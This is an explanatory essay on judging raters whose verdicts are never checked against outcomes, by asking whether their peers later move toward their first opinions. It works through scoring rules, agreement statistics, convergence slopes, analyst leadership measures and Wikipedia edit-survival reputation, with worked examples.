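# Judging raters by whether their peers later come round to them

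## Raters whose judgements are never checked

A rater is a person or body that issues a judgement on an item, such as a grade for an essay, a sustainability score for a company or a probability of rain. The usual way to tell good raters from bad ones is to compare their judgements with what later happened, but many judgements are never checked this way. Nobody will ever observe the "true" sustainability of a mining company, and an outside evaluator who calls the risk of an AI system acceptable may never see an event that proves the opinion right or wrong. One proposal for such cases is to look at the items on which raters disagreed and see who later moved toward whom. If a rater's peers, meaning the other raters who judge the same items, keep coming round to its first opinions, that may be a sign that it saw something early.

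### Scoring against outcomes

Weather forecasting supplies the standard tool. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill beyond knowing that frequency could have said 30% every time and scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double what the formula above would give.)

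Brier worried that forecasters under older systems hedged, or played the system, instead of stating what they thought. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". Squared error does this. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. Statisticians call a rule that gives honest forecasts the best expected score a proper scoring rule. The guarantee depends on scoring forecasts against the weather, which neither the forecaster nor the forecaster's colleagues can influence.

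Credit ratings can be checked in the same way, but more slowly. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to fail to pay its debts, and the grade can later be compared with what happened. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), the agency's own account of its record since 1981, reports that an average of 0.14% of companies rated BBB defaulted within a year, against 2.93% of those rated B and 26.12% of those in the lowest band, CCC/C. The agency also reports a Gini ratio, which compares its ranking of companies with a perfect ranking by default risk. This averages 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven. Identifying defaults takes some judgement, because the agency has to decide which distressed exchanges count. In these exchanges, which made up 59.3% of the defaults in 2024, a troubled company offers its lenders materially less than it had promised. Most of the time,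 though, it is clear whether a company has paid.

### Where the outcome is missing

Sustainability ratings resemble credit ratings, but there is no equivalent of a default to check them against. Agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and Berg (2025), in a repository summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, says the scores will keep diverging because there is no single measurable outcome. *Aggregate Confusion* found average correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of prominent agencies, as *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) reports. The correlation between credit agencies is nearly 0.99, a figure that *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) takes from earlier work by Becker and Milbourn.

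Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, attributed 56% of the divergence between agencies' ratings to measurement (agencies assess the same attribute differently), 38% to scope (they assess different attributes) and 6% to the weights they attach. They also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a firm influenced its scores in particular categories. The 38% is a reason for caution about learning from disagreement, because two agencies that include different things in "sustainability" have answered different questions, and neither has any reason to come round to the other.

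Sometimes an agreed measurement exists but arrives too late. For example, no forecaster alive today will live to be scored on how many people pandemics kill over the next century. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give this as a question that forecasting tournaments cannot settle. They also include the effects of policies, which remain unobserved however long we wait. Whether or not a country imposes a mask mandate, nobody observes how many people would have died had it chosen otherwise. Comparing places with and without mandates is not a reliable substitute, because governments may impose mandates where deaths are already high.

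Acting on a judgement can also make it impossible to check. Suppose an epidemiologist predicts 500,000 deaths if the government does nothing, the government believes it and acts, and 80,000 people die. The prediction may have been accurate or far too high, and we can't tell which from the death count. Similarly, a bank can't check whether it was right to refuse a loan, since the applicant never gets the chance to repay it. The problem is worst for influential raters, because the more people act on a warning, the less we can learn from later events about whether it was right.

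### Substitutes that use judgements from a single moment

When outcomes are missing, raters can still be compared with one another. The simplest methods measure agreement. Suppose two inspectors each pass 90% of buildings. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and 91% gives 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more raters and to numerical scales. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), for example, four openly available language models graded the same answers without seeing any others, and their alpha was only 0.235, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An alpha this low suggests that at least some of the raters are unreliable, but it can't be used to identify which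 ones.

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates how often each rater is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) illustrates it with the original data, in which several anaesthetists graded the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. The model assumes that each patient has a true grade that nobody sees, and that each anaesthetist has a fixed table of error rates (how often, say, they grade a true 2 as a 3). We could count each rater's errors if we knew the true grades, or use Bayes' theorem to work out the probable true grades if we knew the error rates. Since we know neither, the fitting procedure estimates both together, looking for the combination that best explains the observed grades.

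Suppose three inspectors judge whether a bridge is sound, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the model estimates each inspector's accuracy at 80%. Two say "sound" and one says "cracked". The weight for "sound" is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the weight for "cracked" is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, so the model gives an 80% probability that the dissenter is wrong and lowers its estimate of the dissenter's accuracy. The model can also favour a minority answer. If the dissenter's estimated accuracy had been 95%, "cracked" would have been slightly more likely, at 54%. But because the data include no outcomes, that 95% could only have come from agreeing with other raters on other bridges.

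This method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the inspectors' judgements are independent once the true state of the bridge is given, so the multiplication counts a shared error (a mistake that several raters make because they use the same data, method or assumptions) as corroboration. The second is that raters are right more often than wrong. In the software that Pullin and his co-authors describe, the default setting is a weak presumption of 60% accuracy. Consensus theory, a related approach that also estimates competence and the right answers together, depends on a similar assumption. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) tested it on elbow radiographs against follow-up data and found that it recovered accurate diagnoses when the raters were already highly competent.

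A more direct route is to score each rater by how often it agrees with the majority of its peers. Sevüktekin and Singer (2023), in *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation*, give the exact relation for yes-or-no questions with independent errors. If a rater is right with probability *p* and the majority of its peers is right with probability *m*, the rater agrees with that majority with probability

*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*).

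If the majority of a rater's peers is right 80% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with the majority on 74% of questions, and a rater who is right 60% of the time agrees on 56%. The better rater still scores higher, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18.

Karger and colleagues based an incentive on the same idea, which they call reciprocal scoring. Forecasters with good track records are split into separate groups, and each earns more the closer their forecast is to the median of another group. To test the principle, the researchers randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to groups with different rewards and asked them about things that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. People rewarded for matching a panel of proven forecasters did about as well as people rewarded for matching the actual outcomes (standardised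 median errors of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both did better than a group with no reward for accuracy (−0.34). On a second measure, which used participants' whole range of estimates, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the outcome-matching group. This is good evidence that the incentive works when the panel is good, but the panel's members had already proved themselves on questions whose answers could be checked.

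*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different measure for automated classifiers, called rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement does better than the classifier when other human raters mark them both. In the paper's illustration, a classifier scores 1.96, or roughly two people. This is easier to grasp than an abstract score, but it still relies on the raters who do the marking and uses their judgements in place of the truth.

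### The lone correct dissenter

All these methods go wrong when a rater is right and most of her peers are wrong. Suppose four of five inspectors call a bridge sound and the fifth correctly calls it cracked. Her agreement with the others falls, and she is rated as probably mistaken both by a comparison with the majority and by a Dawid–Skene model that rates the five alike. Her record for that day looks the same as that of an inspector who ticked the wrong box.

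If this happens rarely, the damage averages out. If the majority is usually wrong on some class of questions, the ranking reverses. With *m* = 0.4 in Sevüktekin and Singer's formula, a rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with the majority on 42% of questions, while one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 48%. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which a perfect classifier scores only 90% because the human labels it is marked against are 90% correct. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90% if it repeats every one of the humans' mistakes. *The Metanym Game* (2026), which ranks language models partly by how closely their ratings agree with one another, concedes that this is legitimate only where what competent judges share is the truth. On matters of taste, the paper says, it would "launder conformity into competence".

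Resnick and colleagues show that there is no theoretically justified way to score against human labels when three conditions hold together: a true answer exists, nobody can see it, and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. They think this combination is uncommon. They argue that when nobody can observe the truth, it is usually because the concept is subjective, and that even where a true answer exists, obvious mistakes rarely do the same harm as borderline ones. The claim about harm seems right for a hospital worried about its liability. It seems less right for the patient, as they acknowledge when discussing missed tumours, or for anyone standing on the bridge, since a crack that four out of five inspectors overlooked is no less dangerous than an obvious one.

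Rewards make things worse, because a dissenter who knows the rule has a reason to keep quiet. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know. If she expects the other group to have missed it, she does best to ignore it. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all fifty members of the other team miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a panel of five specialists, the chance is 59%. Many of the fields that lack outcomes, where people would most want the remedy, have too few raters for it to work well.

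### Adding time

Suppose somebody keeps the five inspectors' reports and compares them with the inspectors' verdicts two years later. If the other four have since changed their verdict to "cracked", the fifth, who said so first, looks less like someone who ticked the wrong box, because a slip would have given the others no reason to change. This evidence comes from how the inspectors changed their verdicts, without anyone checking the bridge against an official answer.

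Suppose two building surveyors, Marta and Owen, each score the same old house for how badly it needs repair, from 0 (sound) to 100 (unfit to live in). Marta says 70 and Owen says 40. If Marta is the rater we want to score, Owen is her peer, and the gap is her first judgement minus his, or 70 − 40 = 30 points. A year later Owen surveys the house again and says 55. Later convergence is how far a peer subsequently moves toward the rater's first judgement, which here is 15 points, or half the gap. If Owen had stayed at 40 and Marta had come down to 55, he would have received the credit instead. One house is very little evidence, but over many houses and many peers, the share of the gap that closes can serve as a score.

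Whether Owen's move should count in Marta's favour depends on why he moved. If he lifted the floorboards and found rot, he learned independently, because the new evidence did not come from Marta. If he read her report and shifted his number, he copied her. He may have had a good reason, such as thinking that she knows more about old houses than he does, but his 55 is then partly her 70 over again, and counting it in her favour uses her opinion as evidence for itself. Economists call it herding when copying spreads through a whole group of raters. Other cases are less clear. If Marta's report contained photographs of the rot, Owen learned something real about the house, but he learned it from her, so it does not count as independent. If the roof fell in over the winter, his second score is for a house that has changed since they disagreed about it.

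A judgement can change even when the thing judged does not. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, language models graded fixed answers to general-knowledge questions, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside peer answers. Mistral-7B, a small model, rated the same answer higher when the peers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while other models shifted in the opposite direction. Some of this movement could be reasonable, since a judge might learn something about the question from seeing good peers, but it is hard to see how judges that move in opposite directions could all be learning the same thing.

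A table of scores would show the same change, from 40 to 55, for either of Owen's two possible reasons. To tell which reason he had, we need a record of what he had seen before he wrote the second score, especially whether he already had Marta's report.

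## How later convergence is turned into a score

Whatever made Owen change his mind, the scorer starts by measuring how far he moved. Write *x* for the rater's first judgement, *y* for the peer's first judgement and *y′* for the peer's later one. The gap is *x* − *y*, the peer's move is *y′* − *y*, and the share of the gap closed is

(*y′* − *y*) / (*x* − *y*).

For Marta and Owen, the share is 15 / 30 = 0.5. A share of 1 means the peer moved all the way to the rater's first judgement, and 0 means the peer did not move. The share is negative if the peer moved away and greater than 1 if the peer overshot. If the two agreed from the start, there is no gap to close, so the share is undefined.

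### From one gap to many

Suppose Marta disagreed with a peer about each of four houses, and the peers later surveyed the houses again.

| House | Gap | Peer's move | Share closed | Gap × move | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 120 | 400 |
| B | −10 | −2 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 0.2 | 45 | 225 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −0.2 | −5 | 25 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 180 | 750 |

Marta gave house B a lower score than her peer did, so the peer's 2-point drop was a move toward her. On house D, the peer moved away from her.

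The average share is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The gap-closing slope is the slope of the line through the origin that has the smallest total squared error when the moves are plotted against the gaps. It equals the total of the fifth column divided by the total of the sixth, 180 / 750 = 0.24, which is nearly twice the average share.

The average share and the slope differ because small gaps make shares erratic. A surveyor's score might change by a point for no good reason, which changes the share by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, by 0.2 when it is 5 points and by 1 when it is a single point. The average share gives all four houses the same weight, while the slope weights each share by the square of its gap, so house A gets 53% of the weight and house D gets 3%. If the peer on house D had gone up a point instead of down, the average share would have risen from 0.125 to 0.225, but the slope would have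 risen only from 0.24 to 0.25.

If the wobble is about the same size on every house, the slope's weighting gives the most precise estimate. But a few large gaps can determine the score. Without house A, Marta's slope falls to 60 / 350 = 0.17, and a false 60-point gap created by a typing error would carry more weight than all four houses together. It's therefore worth recalculating the slope without the largest gaps.

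A general drift in the peers' scores can also mislead. Suppose surveyors become stricter and every later score is 5 points higher than it would have been. The four moves become 11, 3, 8 and 4, and the slope rises to 330 / 750 = 0.44, although nobody has come closer to Marta's view of how the houses compare. She benefits because most of her gaps were positive. The usual remedy is to let the line cross the vertical axis wherever it fits best, instead of forcing it through the origin. The slope is then 0.26 with or without the drift.

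### Distance to the later panel

Another score, the distance to the later panel, ignores where the peers started. It is the average squared difference between a rater's first judgement and their peers' later judgements, so lower is better. Marta's differences from her peers' later judgements are 14, −8, 12 and 6 points. Their squares average 110, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 10.5 points.

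This score can rank raters very differently from the slope. Suppose another surveyor, Nadia, had given each house exactly the score that the peers first gave it. Her differences from the later panel would be the peers' own moves, 6, −2, 3 and −1, whose squares average 12.5. She scores far better than Marta, although she never disagreed with the peers and so has no slope. The slope is better for finding out whether peers come round when a rater disagrees with them. The distance shows whose first opinion was closest to the panel's later scores, and under some conditions it ranks raters by their true accuracy. But if the peers hardly revise their scores, the distance mostly measures agreement, and a lone dissenter who is right still scores badly.

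Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used a version of this distance on questions that have no answer key. They collected arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics, together with critiques of them, and rated each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. They tested how good their ratings were on 52 critiques of 19 arguments. Four people rated all 52 critiques, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters could not see each other's ratings at this stage.

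The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and some more time in writing, discussing their disagreements and revising their ratings. They were told to change a rating because of something about the argument itself, not only because others disagreed. The researchers had kept the first ratings, so they could measure how far each person had started from the average of the final ratings. They used absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a miss of 0.4 counts twice as much as a miss of 0.2, not four times as much. For most critiques, half the weight went on the overall mark and the rest on the separate qualities.

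The raters' first ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the final average, and their final ratings between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best language model tested, was 0.169 away. The margins of error on the first ratings were as large as 0.028, so the test could not rank the human raters with much confidence.

The comparison with GPT-5 probably favors the humans. The final average seems to include each rater's own final rating. If one of four raters stays at 0.8 and the other three end at 0.4, the average is 0.5, so she is only 0.3 away from it, even though she is 0.4 away from everyone else. The humans could also argue for their ratings in the meetings, and a persuasive rater moves the average toward her own first opinion. GPT-5 had neither advantage. It would be better to score each rater against the average of the other raters' ratings.

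Emery Cooper moved closer to the final average without being persuaded by her colleagues. Before she saw anyone else's ratings, she rechecked most of her own, with the judgements of the best language models available to her, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought the second look had helped much more than the models had. If so, a good part of her original distance came from slips she could find without her colleagues. Across the group, large disagreements most often came from different readings of the same text and different views about how much detail a critique needs. Nearly all of these shrank to 0.3 or less after discussion, and only three stayed large.

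### Using only the timing

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and revise their forecasts during the year. Cooper, Day and Lewis (2001), in *Following the leader*, ranked analysts by the timing of these forecasts, without looking at whether the figures moved closer together. They reasoned that an analyst who has found something new will set off a burst of revisions by rivals, while one who is only catching up will publish at the end of a burst, just before a quiet period.

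To calculate the leader-follower ratio, Wang (2006), in *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts*, takes one forecast by an analyst and adds up how many days earlier each of the five forecasts that other analysts issued just before it came. Wang then adds up the days for the five forecasts issued just after it and divides the first total by the second. A ratio above 1 suggests a leader. In Wang's example, the earlier forecasts came 12, 10, 8, 7 and 5 days before and the later ones 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 days after, so the ratio is 42 / 20 = 2.1. (Wang adds the first five numbers up to 52 and so reports 2.6.) In a second example, the other forecasts came 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 days before and 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 days after, so the ratio is 15 / 35 = 0.43, which indicates a follower.

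A ratio can be large by luck alone. The test assumes that the waiting times are random, with the same average before and after, in which case the ratio follows an F distribution. With five forecasts on each side, it then exceeds 2.3 about one time in ten, so a ratio of 2.1 from a single forecast is weak evidence. Wang kept only analysts with at least five forecasts, so that one lucky forecast could not make someone a leader. She also removed forecasts issued within five days of an earnings announcement, when many analysts are reacting to the same news.

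Cooper, Day and Lewis found that their leaders' forecasts moved share prices more than their followers' did, and that ranking analysts by timeliness was more informative than ranking them by accuracy or by the trading volume around their forecasts. But leaders were not more accurate in Wang's study of analysts who covered technology companies from 1994 to 2003. Half a year ahead, leaders were slightly less accurate than followers, with average scores of 0.486 and 0.512 on a scale from 0 for the least accurate analyst of a company to 1 for the most accurate. One quarter ahead, there was no significant difference. This makes sense, since a follower can read the leader's forecast and improve on it.

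Leadership didn't last long. In a given year, 31.73% of analysts were leaders for at least one company, while 4.60% were leaders three years in a row. Assigning the label at random each year would produce about 3%. Analysts who left the business could not repeat, so the true persistence may be somewhat higher.

The ratio's main weakness for our purpose is that it doesn't measure direction. If Marta publishes a score of 70 and five surveyors rush out reports arguing that she is badly wrong, her ratio is the same as if all five had come round to her.

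### Which of two series gives way

Financial economists have other measures that do use the values, but these need two long series of judgements about the same thing. The standard case is a share that trades on two exchanges. The two prices can differ briefly, but they can't drift apart for long, because both depend on what the company is worth. An error-correction model estimates how strongly each price responds to the gap between them. In simplified form,

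change in *p*₁ = *a*₁ × (last *p*₁ − last *p*₂) + other terms

change in *p*₂ = *a*₂ × (last *p*₁ − last *p*₂) + other terms,

where the other terms are the effects of recent changes in both prices and a random surprise. Normally *a*₁ is negative or zero, because the first price tends to fall when it is the higher one, and *a*₂ is positive or zero. The series that adjusts less is the leader. Putniņš, in *What do price discovery metrics really measure?*, gives the formula for the component share, also known as the Gonzalo–Granger share after the econometricians whose work it uses:

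share of series 1 = *a*₂ / (*a*₂ − *a*₁), and share of series 2 = −*a*₁ / (*a*₂ − *a*₁).

Suppose the first price is 110, the second is 100, *a*₁ is −0.1 and *a*₂ is 0.4. In the next period the first price falls by 1 to 109 and the second rises by 4 to 104. The gap has halved to 5, so the next moves are half as large, to 108.5 and 106. If nothing else happens, the two prices meet at 108. The first price's share is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is the weight of its starting value in the meeting point, 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108.

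The coefficient *a*₂ is a kind of gap-closing slope, since it measures how much of the gap the second series closes in one period. The component share also accounts for the rater's own movement toward her peer. If Owen goes from 40 to 55 while Marta comes down from 70 to 65, the share of the gap that Owen closes is still 0.5. But Marta has closed a sixth of it, so her share of the leadership, calculated in the style of Gonzalo and Granger, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75 instead of 1. This is only an analogy, because a proper estimate would need many rounds of scores from both surveyors.

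Hasbrouck's information share starts from the surprises in each series, which are changes the model could not predict from earlier ones. Some surprises fade, while others permanently change the price on which both markets settle. A market's information share is the proportion of the variation in this shared, lasting price that comes from its surprises. In *One Security, Many Markets*, Hasbrouck (1995) applied the measure to the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones index and found a median share of 92.7% for the New York Stock Exchange. When surprises occur in both markets at the same moment, there is no unique way to divide the variation between them, so researchers report an upper and a lower bound or the average of the two.

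Both measures depend on how noisy a price is as well as how early it moves. Putniņš showed this by simulating pairs of prices that follow the same underlying value, each with its own delay and random noise. The first price always had a delay of five seconds and a noise level of 5. When the second had a delay of seven seconds but a noise level of only 1, its information share was 0.70 and its component share 0.85, so both measures ranked the slower price as the leader. When its noise level was raised to 5 with the same delay, the shares fell to 0.27 and 0.37. Across all 121 combinations of delay and noise, the component share gave the wrong leader in 43 and the information share in 24.

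A third measure that combines the two shares made no such mistakes in his main simulation, although noise affected it somewhat in an alternative one. Mixing speed with steadiness may not be so bad for scoring raters, since anyone deciding whose scores to trust has good reason to prefer a steady surveyor to an erratic one. It is more of a problem for someone who wants to know which surveyor found the rot first.

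Baule and Wilke (2019), in *Of leaders and followers*, used both shares to compare stock analysts with the stock market. They took 36 years of monthly data on large American companies, converted the analysts' average earnings forecast for each company into the share price it implied, and treated this as a second price series. On average, the analysts had 4.6% of the leadership by Hasbrouck's measure (0 to 33.3% for individual companies) and 18.0% by the Gonzalo–Granger measure (0 to 59.3%). The analysts mostly followed the market on either measure, but the two standard measures gave averages that differed fourfold on the same data, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages.

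The analysts' share was smaller for companies that more analysts covered. Baule and Wilke suggest that individual analysts may be reluctant to oppose a consensus that many colleagues share. Another possible explanation they give is that companies with little coverage give their few analysts better information.

### Edits that later authors keep

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so its records show whose changes lasted. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) used these records to compute a reputation score for authors without requiring anyone to rate anyone else. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors undo them. The system later became known as WikiTrust, and Berti-Equille and Borge-Holthoefer (2016) use that name in *Scaling Up Truth Discovery*.

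One rule covers new text. An author receives credit according to the share of the added words that is still there in each of the next ten versions. Another rule covers all changes, including deletions and rearrangements, over the next three versions. It compares the version before the author's change, the version after it and a later version, using the number of word changes that separate them:

(distance from before to later − distance from after to later) / distance from before to after.

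Suppose an author changes 100 words, and a later version differs from the old text by 90 word changes and from the author's text by 30. The result is (90 − 30) / 100 = 0.6. It is 1 if later editors leave everything in place and −1 if they restore the old text. This measure is closely related to the share of the gap closed. If the judgements are numbers on a single scale and the later one falls between the first two, the result equals twice that share minus 1, so Owen's move of half the gap would give 0. Adler and de Alfaro's system was more lenient toward authors whose changes were partly undone, but it multiplied the remaining penalties by about 19.

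The system also gives more weight to later editors with a high reputation. This protects a respected author who removes vandalism, because the vandal can do little harm to her reputation by restoring it. New accounts start with a reputation close to zero, since an author with a bad record could otherwise escape it by registering under another name. As a result, the system can't tell a good newcomer from an author with a bad record.

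Adler and de Alfaro tuned the system on the Italian Wikipedia and tested it on the French one. The French results exclude anonymous authors and weight edits by size. Later editors quickly undid 5.7% of these edits overall and 23.9% of those by authors whose reputation was low at the time. When reputation was simply an author's number of past edits, the second figure was 21.6%, almost as good. The researchers doubted that this count would keep working if authors knew it was the measure, since they could make many pointless edits.

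They also asked seven volunteers to judge the quality of 680 revisions to the Italian Wikipedia. Among the edits that did not last, the volunteers called 66% bad when the author had a low reputation. When the author had a higher one, they called only 16% bad and 68% good. A good edit about a current event can disappear within days because the event has moved on, and a notice that an article needs work disappears when someone does the work. A rater can also fail to bring her peers round for reasons unrelated to quality, so a single failure is weak evidence against her.

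### How long to wait, whom to count and what silence means

All these scores depend on how long we wait. Suppose Owen scores the house 48 after six months, 55 after a year and 62 after two years. The share of the gap closed is then 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73 respectively, so it is only fair to compare raters whose peers have had the same time to reconsider. A short wait misses peers who are slow to look again, while a long one picks up changes in the house itself. Wikipedia's system and the leader-follower ratio both count a fixed number of later versions or forecasts instead of days, which suits subjects that get very different amounts of attention. Adler and de Alfaro recommended that a live site reduce the weight of later versions gradually, because authors who knew about a sharp cut-off could adapt to it.

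The choice of peers matters as much. Suppose Marta gives a house 50, one peer gives it 40 and another gives it 60, and both later settle on 50. Each peer's gap with Marta has closed, but their average was 50 all along, so a score based on the average would show no convergence. Measuring each gap separately keeps more information, but two peers from the same firm may move together, and counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Weighting peers by reputation reduces the influence of careless ones, but it is somewhat circular because each rater's reputation then depends on the others'. It also makes sense to leave out peers who, like some of the sustainability agencies, were answering a different question.

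On Wikipedia, text that later editors leave alone counts fully in its author's favour, because they had the chance to remove it. But when the score is based on gaps between raters, a peer who doesn't move counts against the rater. Suppose Marta has a gap of 20 points on each of ten houses. Her peers resurvey two of them, move 10 points toward her each time, and never look at the other eight again. Her slope is 400 / 4,000 = 0.1 if we count all ten houses, and 400 / 800 = 0.5 if we count only the two that were resurveyed.

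The higher figure is fairer if the peers chose which houses to revisit for reasons unrelated to Marta's scores, such as a fixed inspection schedule. But if they file a new report only when they have changed their minds, the eight houses without one may include several where they looked again and still thought she was wrong. A missing report doesn't show whether anyone looked again, so peers need to record the date of every second look, even when the score stays the same.

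## When later convergence tracks accuracy

Suppose that Marta's peers record the date of every second look and never see her reports. Any real learning behind their later scores is then independent of her. This is the best case for judging her by later convergence, and a little algebra shows how the two main scores, the gap-closing slope and the distance to the later panel, relate to her accuracy.

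### Peers who learn independently

Each house has a true score that nobody observes. Marta's and the peer's first judgements each equal the true score plus an error. Before judging the house again, the peer gets new evidence, such as a reading from a damp meter, which also equals the true score plus an error. All three errors average zero and are unrelated to one another and to the true score. *V* is the variance of Marta's error (her average squared error), *U* is the variance of the peer's and *S* is the variance of the new evidence's. The peer's second judgement lies a fraction *k* of the way from their first judgement to the new evidence.

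The true score cancels out of the gap, which is Marta's error minus the peer's first error, so the average squared gap is *V* + *U*. The peer's move is *k* times the difference between the evidence's error and the peer's first error. When we multiply the gap by the move, the products of unrelated errors average out to zero. All that remains is the peer's first error multiplied by itself, which gives an average of *kU*. The slope is this average divided by the average squared gap:

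slope = *kU* / (*V* + *U*).

The same reasoning gives the distance to the later panel:

distance = *V* + *W*, where *W* = (1 − *k*)²*U* + *k*²*S*.

*W* is the error variance of the peer's later judgement and is the same for every rater we score. A more accurate rater therefore has a higher slope and a shorter distance. Take two raters, A and B, with *U* = *S* = 2 and *k* = 0.5, so that *W* = 1.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
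|---|---|---|
| Error variance *V* | 1 | 4 |
| Slope | 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3 | 1 / (4 + 2) = 1/6 |
| Distance to the later panel | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

If the errors are normally distributed and each house has one peer, the expected difference between the slopes reaches twice its standard error at about 30 houses, and the expected difference between the distances does so at about 25. B's error variance is four times A's, so telling apart two raters of similar quality would take far more houses.

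Financial economists rely on a result like the one for the distance. They can't observe the volatility of a share price directly, so they compare forecasts of it with a noisy stand-in. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) identifies which scoring rules still rank forecasts correctly when the stand-in is noisy but unbiased. Squared error does so here because the noise adds the same *W* to everyone's score. But *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two rules with this property can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, so we still have to decide which kinds of error matter most.

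Both scores depend on who the peers are, so neither carries over from one group to another. If A's peers were more careful, with *U* = 0.5, her slope would fall to 0.25 / 1.5 = 1/6, the same as B's. A constant bias changes the distance but not the slope, provided the line's intercept isn't fixed. If A added 3 points to every house, her distance would rise from 2 to 11, while her slope would still be 1/3.

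In this model, the average squared gap at the start is 3 for A and 6 for B. That gives the same ranking, so we didn't need to wait for the peers to change their minds. The peers' moves contribute the same *kU* to everyone's slope, so the slopes differ only because raters started at different distances from the peers.

Waiting becomes worthwhile when a rater and a peer share an error. Suppose rater C has an error variance of 2 but uses the same faulty damp meter as the peer, so the product of their errors averages 1.8. C's average squared gap is only 2 + 2 − 3.6 = 0.4, so C looks the most accurate of the three. If the peer then gets evidence that doesn't depend on the meter, C's slope is 0.5 × (2 − 1.8) / 0.4 = 0.25, which correctly puts C between A and B.

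This is how later convergence could help the lone correct dissenter. The distance helps less here. C's distance is 1.2, better than A's 2, because the peer's later judgement still contains half of the shared error. The slope can also put two raters in the wrong order if they share different amounts of error with the peer. But as long as the new evidence is independent of them both, a slope above *k*/2 means the rater is more accurate than the peer.

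### A rater who never looks

A rater who knows nothing can still have a positive slope. Suppose two houses both have a true score of 50. Owen first scores them 56 and 44. His second survey halves each error, so his later scores are 53 and 47. Felix, who has never visited either house, tosses a coin for each and writes down 70 for heads and 30 for tails. Owen's first score and Felix's score can combine in four equally likely ways.

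| Owen's first score | Felix's score | Gap | Owen's move | Gap × move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 70 | 14 | −3 | −42 |
| 56 | 30 | −26 | −3 | 78 |
| 44 | 70 | 26 | 3 | 78 |
| 44 | 30 | −14 | 3 | −42 |

The products add up to 72 and the squared gaps to 1,744, so Felix's slope is 0.04. When Owen's first score is too high, the error lowers his gap with every rater, and he later corrects the score downward. Because the same error affects both sides of the regression, he appears to come round to any rater.

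The slope formula also covers this case. Suppose true scores have a variance of 9 across houses, and so do the random numbers. A random rater's error variance is then 18, and the slope against the peers of A and B is 1 / (18 + 2) = 0.05. Giving every house the average score would produce a higher slope, 1 / (9 + 2) = 0.09. The random rater's slope can be much higher with careless peers. If the peers' error variance were 18, the slope would be 9 / (18 + 18) = 0.25, which is more than B gets from careful peers.

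We can therefore compare A's slope with B's if they had the same peers over the same period, but we can't conclude much from A's slope alone. As a simple safeguard, we can shuffle a rater's scores among the houses at random and recalculate the slope. The shuffled scores keep the rater's general habits, such as a liking for extreme numbers, but contain no information about particular houses. Shuffling A's scores would reduce the slope from 0.33 to about 0.05.

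### Peers who already use their evidence efficiently

The trap disappears if the peers' own first judgements can't be used to predict their revisions. Suppose Owen knows that most houses score about 40, and a hurried inspection gives him a reading of 70. An extreme reading is probably extreme partly by luck, so he should report something lower, perhaps 60. If he adjusts his readings by the right amount, his next revision will average zero whatever he first reported, and Felix's slope will be zero too.

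In the example with A and B, the peer gives equal weight to two equally reliable surveys but doesn't take into account what most houses are like. If the peer took this into account correctly both times, and true scores again had a variance of 9, A's slope would be 0.28 and B's 0.13. Both slopes would still be positive because A and B know things about the houses that the peer has yet to learn.

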